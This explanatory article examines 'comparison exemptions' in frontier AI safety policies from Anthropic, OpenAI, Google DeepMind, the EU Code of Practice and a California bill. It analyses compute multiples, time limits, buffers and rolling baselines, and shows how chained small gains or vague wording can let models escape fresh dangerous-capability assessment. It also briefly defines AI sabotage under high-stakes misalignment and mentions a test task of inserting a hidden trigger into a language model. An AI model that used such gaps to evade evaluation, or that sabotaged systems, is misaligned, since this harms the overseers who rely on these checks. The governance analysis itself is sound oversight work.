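# Exemptions for AI models no more capable than ones already assessed

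## What a comparison exemption is and what it is made of

Before releasing their most advanced models, AI developers test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. A comparison exemption is a rule that spares a new model some or all of this testing if it is no more than a set margin more capable than a model already assessed. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have each included a version in their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the non-profit that first proposed these policies. The European Union has a comparison exemption in its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that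 they comply with the EU's AI Act, and California legislators considered one in 2024.

Suppose a developer has put model A through every test its policy requires and has released it. Six weeks later, the developer has a slightly better model, B. It may be A after another round of training, or A with better tools and more time to reason. B scores a few points higher on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks used to compare models, and nobody at the company expects it to pose dangers that A did not. A comparison exemption lets the developer confirm with a quick check that the gain is small, and then release B based largely on A's results.

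### What a full assessment costs

A full assessment is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, expert review and risk analysis that a rule requires when no exemption applies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes one. Staff identify who might misuse the model, by which route, and which missing skill now holds them back. They run tests that should give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and they check that a low score reflects the model and not a badly built test. They have to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using a version without the safety training that makes a model refuse. They also forecast how far the scores will rise before the next round. They put all of this in a report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, use to make their decision.

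Anthropic wanted its staff to finish within about a month. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice for the most capable models, gives a similar figure of at least 20 business days for most risks and methods of testing. It also calls for testers with something like a doctorate or three years' work in the relevant field. They need computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find the software faults and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. Independent outside evaluators should run tests too. The deeper tests in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) include laboratory studies in biology and attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

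If a full assessment takes four weeks and a new version arrives every six, a team would spend two thirds of its time assessing, much of it confirming its previous findings.

The most obvious reason for an exemption is therefore to avoid unnecessary work. Signatories of the European Code accept that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that they need not repeat assessments that still apply to the model. OpenAI's reason in April 2025 was that it was releasing better models more often than before, because advances in reasoning let it improve them with less new training. It wanted automated evaluations that could keep up, with periodic deeper studies to check that the automated ones were still reliable.

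Anthropic's experience gave it a less obvious reason. Its first policy called for a full assessment at least every three months. According to the list of changes at the back of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this schedule pushed teams to evaluate often at the expense of more thorough testing and of work on better methods. Anthropic lengthened the period to six months in October 2024. Its log of policy updates (2026) reports that the company had finished the last round before this change three days late, and had used the extra days to get better performance from the model. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

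This is believable, but it is one company's account of a deadline it had just missed and was about to relax. It is also evidence only about whether three months is long enough for good work, not about how large a gain in capability can safely go without a fresh assessment.

### The working parts

To apply an exemption to B, the developer needs an earlier model to compare it with, called the reference model. The reference model has usually had a full assessment, though the European Code also allows models that were on the market before the Code was published. The developer also needs a way to measure the capability of both models, which can be benchmark scores, expert judgement or effective compute. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If B has four times the effective compute of A, it performs as well as A would have if the developer had trained A with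 four times the computation. The screening test is the quick check that applies the chosen measure to determine whether B needs a full assessment. The margin is the largest gain over the reference model that still leaves B exempt.

Some exemptions also expire. A model keeps improving after its main training run through post-training enhancements such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), tools, better prompts and longer reasoning. Anthropic had no good way to measure their combined effect, so it required a full assessment after six months, however little the model's benchmark scores had changed.

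Someone also has to decide whether B passes, and in the three companies' policies that is the developer. OpenAI, for instance, leaves doubtful cases to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders. Signatories of the European Code also make the comparison themselves, but they have to justify it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on such models.

The rules differ most in which requirements they waive for an exempt model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model inside the margin needed no further testing. A signatory of the European Code still has to assess the model in-house, but doesn't need outside evaluators or the six-monthly update of its report. The Code's provision for published summaries doesn't apply to exempt models either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,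 which sets out how the company meets European and Californian law, adopts the exemption from the six-monthly update. Anthropic's 2026 policy waives only the requirement to publish a separate risk analysis for the model between the company's regular reports. A loose margin is therefore a much bigger concession under Anthropic's 2025 policy than under its 2026 policy.

A flat cut-off applies to each model without reference to earlier ones. Under the AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model below that threshold is not subject to the presumption. A comparison exemption relies on the clearance of the earlier model, so any mistake in that clearance also undermines B's exemption.

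### Two baselines on one line

Imagine that a single number could express how capable a model is in one dangerous field, such as cyberattacks.

```
60      68      76                      100
|-------|-------|-----------------------|
A       B       C                       capability threshold
```

The mark at 100 is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards. Real models have crossed such thresholds. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced the company's first model at the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

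Testers have placed A at 60, so the buffer, the distance between its assessed capability and the threshold, is 40 points. Suppose the margin is 10 points. B, at 68, is exempt because it is only 8 points above A. Whether C, at 76, is also exempt depends on the baseline. A fixed baseline is the last model that had a full assessment, which is still A. C's gain is then 16 points, so it needs a full assessment. A rolling baseline is the most recent cleared model, even if that model was itself exempt. That is B, so C's gain is 8 points and it is exempt too.

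A margin makes sense only if it is smaller than the buffer. Anthropic's first policy set a margin of four times effective compute and a buffer of six times, so that a model could use up the whole margin and still fall short of the threshold. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had no technique for predicting a buffer with confidence. It dropped the figure for the buffer but kept the fourfold margin. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could set a smaller margin for a model that was only just below it. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind promised early-warning tests that would leave "an adequate safety buffer" between rounds of evaluation, but gave no figure. The European Code has a similar requirement,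 though what it calls a "safety margin" is a buffer in the sense used here.

A's score of 60 is uncertain. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do, and weak elicitation produces a score that is too low. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. Suppose A should have scored 75 and the testers underrated B by the same 15 points, so that B should have scored 83. The comparison between the two is still correct, but both are much closer to the threshold than the company believes.

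A claim that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one holds only if the screening test picks up the differences that matter, and if the last model's clearance was sound and has remained so as tools and prompting improved. When the exemption is used repeatedly, the claim also depends heavily on which model counts as "the last one". If each model is compared with its immediate predecessor, ten gains of 8 points, each inside the margin, would take a developer's models from 60 to 140.

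### The main rules side by side

The California row describes early drafts of Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The Google DeepMind row follows version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

| Rule | Reference model | Measure | Margin | Expiry | Who decides | What it spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–25 | last model with a full assessment | effective compute | less than 4× | three months, later six | Anthropic; its officer can order a full assessment anyway | all further testing |
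| Anthropic, 2026 | all models whose risks it has publicly analysed | judgement | short of "significantly more capable" | next general report, every 3–6 months | Anthropic | a separate published analysis |
| OpenAI, 2025 | earlier or parent model | judgement | short of an "unexpectedly significant" gain | none | Safety Advisory Group, if in doubt | the framework's tests and reports |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | earlier version of the model | new capabilities and performance | short of a "material" gain | none | Google DeepMind | a further risk assessment |
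| European Commission, Code of Practice | model through the full process, or older than the Code | light benchmarks, plus known differences | negligible, or minor with no material added risk | six months after the reference model loses its status | developer, with reasons to the AI Office | outside evaluators, six-monthly updates |
| California bill, 2024 | model already exempt, or a smaller one plainly without hazardous abilities | benchmarks and general capability | none | none | developer | most of the bill's safety duties |

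Entries like these go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, and Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Of the rules that allow any gain, only Anthropic's older one stated the allowed gain as a number. The rest depend on words such as "significant", "material" and "minor", which the developer's own staff are the first to interpret.

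## Triggers set by multiples of compute and months elapsed

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic required a full assessment of a new Claude model if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of other improvements had built up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also started with compute multiples, of two and six respectively. All three companies have since dropped these numbers.

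### How the preliminary assessment worked

Anthropic called its screening test the preliminary assessment and its full assessment the comprehensive one. It introduced the test in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, and kept the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Staff had to find out whether a model was "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". A model counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of these conditions:

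- It was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic defined as "4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated", measured in calendar time.

The compute limit is measured from a baseline that stays fixed until the next full assessment, so small increases from one model to the next can compound and trigger one. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third has 3.4 times the baseline compute and is still exempt, but the fourth has 5.1 times and needs a full assessment.

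Anthropic did not say when the six months begin. Presumably they run from the last full assessment, but an assessment takes about a month, and testers may choose their tools and prompts at the start. If the six months run from the day they finish, their methods could be seven months old before anyone has to test again. The limit also applied to existing models, so a model already on sale could come due for a full assessment even if Anthropic had released nothing since.

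Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below both limits. Claude Opus 4.1, an August 2025 update, was one such model. The Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment, but the policy gave no criteria for doing so. If a model reached either limit, staff had to carry out the full assessment, and Anthropic wanted a decision within about a month of the model reaching it.

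If a model turned out to need stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would not train another of "comparable or greater capabilities", defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute", until its security had caught up. Anthropic therefore allowed no gain in effective compute once a model had crossed a capability threshold without the matching safeguards, although it accepted a gain of almost fourfold while it believed its models were well below a threshold.

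### Estimating effective compute

Training compute alone is a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique. Staff would estimate it from metrics such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. From 2024, Anthropic expressed a gain in effective compute as a multiple, K, of the baseline model's training compute.

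Anthropic did not publish a procedure, but the definition implies one. Engineers train a series of small models with the baseline model's recipe, using more computation for each, and record their losses. The losses usually lie on a smooth curve, which they can extend to larger models. They then measure the new model's loss on the same text and use the curve to find how much computation the baseline recipe would have needed to reach that loss. Dividing that amount by the computation spent on the baseline model gives K.

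Suppose the loss falls in proportion to C^−α, where C is training computation and α is a small positive number that describes how fast more computation helps. Then

```
K = (baseline model's loss / new model's loss)^(1/α)
```

Engineers who know how much each source of improvement contributes can also calculate effective compute by multiplying the contributions. A model with 1.5 times the baseline's training computation and algorithms twice as efficient has 1.5 × 2 = 3 times the baseline's effective compute, so it is exempt. A model with twice the computation and algorithms 2.2 times as efficient has 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 times the baseline's effective compute, so it needs a full assessment, even though neither improvement alone reaches a factor of four.

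The losses of these two models are closer together than their multiples, which makes the models harder to tell apart. If α is 0.05, the exempt model's loss is 5.3% lower than the baseline's, and the other model's is 7.1% lower. A 1% error in comparing the losses changes K by about 22%, enough to lower the second model's K from 4.4 to 3.6 and exempt it. This value of α is only an illustration, but K is very sensitive to small errors in the loss whenever α is small.

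The choice of test material also matters. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the whole method an open research question. A model might gain as much in coding as an eightfold increase in computation would bring, but only as much in science as a 1.5-fold increase would. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the two gains is 4.75, and the model needs a full assessment. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, is about 3.5, and the model is exempt, even though its gain in coding might matter a great deal for cyberattacks. Both ways of averaging are defensible, so a policy needs to specify one to determine whether this model is exempt.

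It is also unclear whether the compute limit covered gains made after the main training run. The phrase "automated tests in risk-relevant domains" suggests tests of the finished model. But Anthropic's definition refers to the performance of "a pretrained model", one that has been through the main run and little else, and the company planned to track effective compute during that run. On the second reading, if Anthropic gave an already assessed model months of extra training in reasoning, its effective compute would stay the same, however much better it became at solving problems. The new model would be exempt until the six months ran out, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped in.

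### Which limit comes first

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows fourfold in 12 × ln 4 / ln g months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a usable value for g in a footnote, although the company had abandoned the fourfold limit by then. The footnote defines a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and its example of normal progress is a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a total of 9x. At that pace, effective compute takes about 7.6 months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit comes first, when effective compute has only tripled.

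If progress were twice as fast, two years of ninefold growth would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81x a year. It would grow fourfold in about 3.8 months, reaching the compute limit before the six-month limit. With the six-month limit alone, staff would not test again until effective compute had grown ninefold. At 16x a year, it would reach both limits at the same time.

The 9x figure is an illustration. While the fourfold limit was in force, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had actually grown about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2x for more computation, 2.8x for better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3x for post-training enhancements. At 35x a year, effective compute grows fourfold in 4.7 months. Without the post-training gains, the rate is 11.8x a year and fourfold growth takes 6.7 months. Whether the fourfold limit or the time limit came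 first therefore depended on whether staff counted post-training gains towards the fourfold limit, and Anthropic said it had no good measure of those gains.

Any such calculation assumes smooth growth, but a single company's models do not improve smoothly. A new main training run can bring a tenfold gain at once. The updates that follow often build on the same pretrained model, so they may add very little by a measure based on pretraining. In practice, the compute limit probably applied to new generations of models, and the six-month limit was the main check on the updates between them.

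The schedule would have been very hard to keep when the results mattered most. One of the capability thresholds Anthropic used as a danger signal was AI that speeds up AI development so much that effective compute grows about 1,000-fold in a year. At that pace, effective compute grows fourfold every 2.4 months, so staff who took a month over each full assessment would have spent more than 40% of their time on assessments.

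### The first version and its buffer

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, had no preliminary assessment. The company promised to run its dangerous-capability tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to keep up with changes in fine-tuning and tools. It expected to test more often as models became more dangerous, perhaps after every twofold increase in effective compute.

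Anthropic worried that it might accidentally train a model past a capability threshold, since serious tests take time and are hard to run on a partly trained model. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the threshold, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the two. It chose six so that the gap would be larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests.

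The gap between the fourfold trigger and the sixfold buffer let training continue while staff ran the tests. Suppose a 90-day training run will end with a model at six times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute grows roughly in proportion to the computation spent, so the model passes the fourfold mark around day 60. Testers then have about 30 days before the model could use up the buffer.

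Knowing whether a test left a sixfold buffer is much harder. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five sample tasks of a kind that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple computer worm or adding a hidden trigger to a language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the warning if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic described the 50% mark as a cautious choice that implemented the buffer, but gave no evidence that a model at that mark was a factor of six below the threshold, rather than two or twenty.

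A year later, in a review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported the late tests and the missing elicitation techniques, and said that testers in one field had not designed their evaluations to establish the buffer. It also acknowledged that it had replaced its sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Staff had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead of a measured buffer. The company saw little risk in this for the time being because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

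The missed deadline is the least important of these lapses. At a growth rate of 35x a year, three days add about 3% to effective compute. Weak elicitation and an unproven buffer are more serious because they affect the starting point of every later comparison. If staff underrated the baseline model by an unknown amount, the fourfold limit was measured from the wrong point. Anthropic judged the risk of serious underrating to be low, but it was assessing its own work.

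Doubling the time limit from three months to six also increased how far a model could get ahead of the last one tested while staying within both limits. Anthropic informally estimates that post-training enhancements are worth 3x a year. If they come on top of the gains measured in pretraining, they are worth about 1.3x over three months. A model just inside both limits of the first policy could therefore be at most 4 × 1.3 = 5.3 times ahead, which is within the sixfold buffer. Over six months the enhancements are worth 1.7x, and the maximum rises to 6.9 times, which exceeds the buffer. Anthropic avoided this conflict by dropping the sixfold figure in the same revision that doubled the time limit, without stating a new buffer. The estimate behind this calculation is rough, and few models would come close to both limits at once.

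### Whether staff had to check

A limit has no effect if nobody checks whether a model has reached it. In versions 2.0 to 2.2, Anthropic promised to "routinely test models" and to run preliminary assessments "as needed", but gave no frequency for either.

On a lenient reading, Anthropic decided when to check a model, so a model could pass the fourfold mark unnoticed without any breach of the policy. On a stricter reading, the rest of the text removes most of that freedom. Anthropic wanted to finish a full assessment within about a month of a model reaching a limit, which is possible only if someone is watching for that moment. It also planned to track effective compute throughout the main training run. Staff can tell that six months have passed without measuring anything about the model.

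The stricter reading fits the policy's purpose better, but it depends on less firm wording than the first policy's. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct an evaluation" at each interval. In 2024 it planned to track effective compute and hoped, "ideally", to finish in a month.

Readers argued at the time about how much the revision had loosened the policy as a whole. One critic objected that Anthropic had replaced fixed tests with the judgement of its own executives, who have a strong incentive to release models. Another reader answered that the first policy had not fixed its tests in full detail either, and that executives could not declare a model safe on their own, since they could only accept or reject a case that staff had made. The critic conceded both points but maintained that the first policy had at least tied its consequences to a stated result, such as passing half of a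 set of tasks.

That remaining objection is a good one against the full assessment, but it is weaker against the rule for when an assessment was due, which in 2024 still consisted of two numbers.

### The twofold and sixfold versions

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. METR noted that August that three of them had already published detailed policies. All three used a multiple of effective compute as a trigger.

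OpenAI chose the smallest multiple of compute. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk in each of four fields and called for tests on versions of a model that staff had fine-tuned for the misuse in question. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to evaluate all its most advanced models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

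In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said it had avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capability could rise dramatically without much more scale, for example through better algorithms. This concern only partly applies to effective compute, which is meant to count better algorithms. It applies more strongly to capability gains that come after training.

Google DeepMind chose the largest multiple and the softest wording. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, it wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its tests would give a warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical summary, took this to mean a buffer of at least six times effective compute. That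 is the smallest buffer that works with a sixfold interval, and it leaves no time to run the tests. Anthropic's buffer, by comparison, was 1.5 times its interval.

The table shows how many months it would take to reach each multiple at steady rates of 9x a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, and 35x a year, Anthropic's estimate.

| Rule | Multiple | Time limit | Buffer | Months at 9× a year | Months at 35× a year |
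|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | no fixed interval | no figure | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 6× | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 3 months | no figure | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Anthropic, 2024–26 | 4× | 6 months | no figure | 7.6 | 4.7 |

If effective compute had grown at a steady pace, all three companies would have tested about once a quarter under their early policies, despite their very different multiples. OpenAI would have reached its twofold mark every two to four months. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have reached their three-month limits long before their multiples. For the multiple to come first, effective compute would have had to grow more than 256-fold a year under Anthropic's first policy, and almost 1,300-fold under Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's move from three months to six therefore affected the frequency of testing more than any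 other change.

The multiples mattered more within a single large training run. Suppose a new model will end up with 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor. OpenAI would have tested it during training at 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the predecessor's effective compute. Anthropic's first policy required tests at 4 and 16 times. Google DeepMind, if it applied its interval during training, would have tested at 6 times. Testing during training gives a developer the chance to stop before it has built a dangerous model. A schedule based only on months elapsed can't guarantee that chance when one run increases effective compute this much.

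### Why the companies dropped the numbers

OpenAI's twofold rule required a test at every doubling of compute during a training run, but training runs became a less reliable sign of progress. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI was improving its models "sometimes without major new training runs". The rule would not have triggered a test for improvements made without a training run. OpenAI did not give this as its reason for abandoning the rule, but it is the obvious one.

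Google DeepMind published a second version of its framework in February 2025 and a third that September, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. By the third version, the company was asking whether a gain was "material".

Anthropic kept its compute multiple the longest, until it completely rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its list of changes gives no separate reason for dropping the fourfold limit, but the policy's history suggests that little justification for it remained. The company had relied on a larger, sixfold buffer to make a fourfold interval safe, then found that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Since 2024 it had warned that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that it might replace it. A growing share of progress was coming from post-training work that the company could not convert into effective compute. At the pace pretraining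 was growing, the six-month limit would also usually have been reached before the fourfold one.

A precise rule for when to run a full assessment is less useful if the assessment can't give a firm answer, and the assessments had become less clear-cut. Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

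The rewrite also removed much of the purpose of a buffer, which Anthropic had wanted so that it could stop training just short of a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, pointed out that the new version dropped the commitment to pause. A company that hasn't promised to stop at a threshold has less need to know exactly how close it is. GovAI was particularly concerned that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

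Anthropic has kept a trigger based on elapsed time but dropped the one based on multiples of compute. It now publishes a general report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and between reports it asks whether a new model is "significantly more capable". Multiples of effective compute appear only as an example in its definition of a doubled rate of AI progress. Anthropic has revised that threshold twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

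One advantage of the numerical limits over the wording that replaced them was that a company could be caught breaking them. Anthropic's review could identify tests as three days late because the policy had set a limit of three months. The fourfold limit was harder to check, since outsiders could not see the training data, the loss curves or the weights given to each field. But Anthropic's staff could calculate a multiple and compare it with four, and an auditor with the same records could have repeated the calculation.

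## Triggers left to the developer's judgement

The wording that replaced the numbers leaves each company's staff to judge how large a gain calls for further scrutiny. Anthropic partly makes up for this vagueness by reporting regularly on all its public models, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's exemptions have no time limit.

### Anthropic's triggers between reports

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has centred on the Risk Report, a public account of how dangerous its models are, how well its safeguards work and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Between reports, the company sometimes has to publish a separate analysis of a single model. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July and was still current in December 2026, Anthropic set two triggers:

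- **Public models:** Anthropic releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all the models it has already analysed in public for risks from chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research.
- **Internal models:** Anthropic determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has analysed in public. It then has 30 days to publish.

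High-stakes misalignment here means that an AI with access to sensitive systems might sabotage them and so make a later catastrophe much more likely. Automated research means that AI takes over, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

The trigger for public models depends on capability, while the one for internal models depends on risk. A model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for example if staff let it work unsupervised on more of the company's systems. The internal trigger can catch this change. But if Anthropic opened a model to everyone after offering it only to vetted customers, that would not set off the public trigger, because the model would be no more capable than before.

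Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own finding. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably covers deciding what "significantly" means. The 30-day period for an internal model starts on the day the company reaches its finding, not the day staff start using the model, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

### How version 3.3 moved the baseline

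Anthropic changed the baseline for these triggers in May 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a public model needed a separate discussion if it was a significant advance on the models in the latest Risk Report, so the baseline stayed fixed from one Risk Report to the next. In version 3.4, the baseline includes every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and test results. In its list of changes, Anthropic attributes the new wording to version 3.3 and describes it only as refining the approach to updates on individual models.

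The earlier example, where A scored 60, B 68 and C 76, illustrates the effect if we add a fourth model, D, at 84. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers only A, staff treat a gain of more than 10 points as significant, and Anthropic publishes a system card with some risk analysis for each later model.

| Model | Score | Gain over A | Analysis due under version 3.1? | Gain over the last model analysed | Analysis due under version 3.4? |
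|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 68 | 8 | no | 8 | no |
| C | 76 | 16 | yes | 8 | no |
| D | 84 | 24 | yes | 8 | no |

The new baseline changes only when Anthropic publishes an analysis. If Anthropic had released B without one, it would still have to compare C with A. If every system card contains a thorough analysis, the public loses little, because the trigger only ever required a published analysis.

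The analyses could be thin. Anthropic sets detailed standards for Risk Reports but none for the analysis that moves the baseline. An analysis of one of the three risks might be enough, since the policy joins them with "or". Anthropic could explain in a paragraph of B's system card that B is much like A, and later explain in C's system card that C is much like B. Under version 3.1, Anthropic would have had to explain how C's abilities changed the Risk Report's analysis, which would have meant comparing C with A.

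Anthropic also changed the trigger for internal models. In version 3.0, it compared them with its public models. In version 3.1, it compared them with the models in a prior Risk Report, which can include internal ones, and it now compares them with every model it has publicly analysed. It also now considers fewer risks. Version 3.1 covered all the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons, but an internal model that is much better at designing such weapons, and no more worrying in other ways, no longer sets off the trigger. Misuse by outsiders is a smaller concern before release, but somebody could still steal the model.

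Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic had used a trigger that relied on judgement but had a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Staff had to decide what "clearly" meant, but they had to compare each new model with Opus 4.5, so they could not avoid the commitment by releasing a series of models that were each only slightly more capable than the last.

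### The Risk Report as a counterweight

The regular Risk Report limits how long a series of exempt models can continue. It must cover every public model, however small the gain over the last one, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each type of threat, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. This assessment matters more than the schedule, because a series of comparisons can show that each step was small without measuring how much risk the latest model poses.

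Since version 3.4, a model could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, compared with six months under earlier versions. Anthropic can now set a cut-off date up to 30 days before a report comes out, and a model released just after the cut-off may have to wait for the next report, which can appear six months after the current one. In seven months, effective compute grows about 3.6-fold at the rate of 9x a year used above, and about eightfold at 35x a year.

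The report itself contains a second exemption based on comparison. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification", to avoid repeating itself. It suggests the same approach for the whole industry, where one analysis might cover a broad category of models. This is reasonable if the conclusion is based on the most capable model in the group. But if the analysis mainly concerns an older model, a newer one that didn't meet the trigger could again go without close examination.

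Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft of version 3.0. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a secondhand account, he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The Risk Report partly addresses this worry, since Anthropic must state the overall level of risk at least twice a year. But a high level of risk doesn't automatically stop a release, because Anthropic can publish a report that acknowledges significant risk and argue that the benefits justify it.

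### OpenAI's testing scope

OpenAI's exemption is part of a broader rule about which models need testing at all. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already address the risks. A Safeguards Report sets out how OpenAI's protections reduce a particular danger and how well they work. OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that need testing:

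- every frontier model it plans to release, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3;
- any agentic system, meaning one that can carry out tasks on its own, that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- an existing model under significantly different conditions, for example once customers can fine-tune it or download it, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply;
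- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

OpenAI says in a footnote that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent below its High threshold will ordinarily need no "additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and quantizing means storing a model's internal numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run.

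OpenAI's rule covers changes in access, which Anthropic's public trigger does not cover. It also clearly requires testing for a new frontier model, even one only slightly better than the last. The exemption applies to updates and derived models, and its wording raises several problems.

The word "unexpectedly" makes the margin depend on a forecast. Suppose staff expect one update to gain 10 points on a test of dangerous abilities and another to gain 1 point. The first gains 10 as expected, but the second gains 5. Read literally, the example covers only the second update, although the first gained twice as much. OpenAI may mean a larger gain than incremental updates usually bring. The general rule would also cover the first update if it had a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

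That general rule weakens once a model has crossed the High threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds in each field, High and Critical. Once OpenAI has written a Safeguards Report for a High model, a more capable version that is still well short of Critical may pose only risks that the report already addresses. An update could therefore take the model much of the way from High to Critical without falling under the general rule. Whether the update needed testing would depend on the word "unexpectedly", or on whether OpenAI classed it as a new frontier model.

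The footnote covers very different changes. Quantizing a model usually makes it cheaper to run, not more capable. Fine-tuning can change a model much more, and OpenAI itself suggests that testers fine-tune a model before assessing it if the company plans to make it downloadable, because attackers could do the same. The footnote also doesn't make clear whether "additional safety measures" means tests, safeguards or both. If it means only safeguards, the footnote doesn't exempt staff from checking whether capability has increased.

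The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but someone must first recognize that a case is doubtful. If the team behind an update considers it routine, the group may never hear about it.

This version still appeared to be the latest in early December 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced a rewrite because the framework, much of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. When it gave Astra that rating on September 1, its announcement still linked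 to the 2025 version.

### Google DeepMind's rule for later versions

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has a simpler rule: a later version of an already assessed model needs a further risk assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a "material" increase in performance. This avoids OpenAI's problem with forecasts, since a large gain counts whether or not anyone expected it. The criterion of new capabilities is also useful, because a model might learn to do something dangerous while its average score hardly changes.

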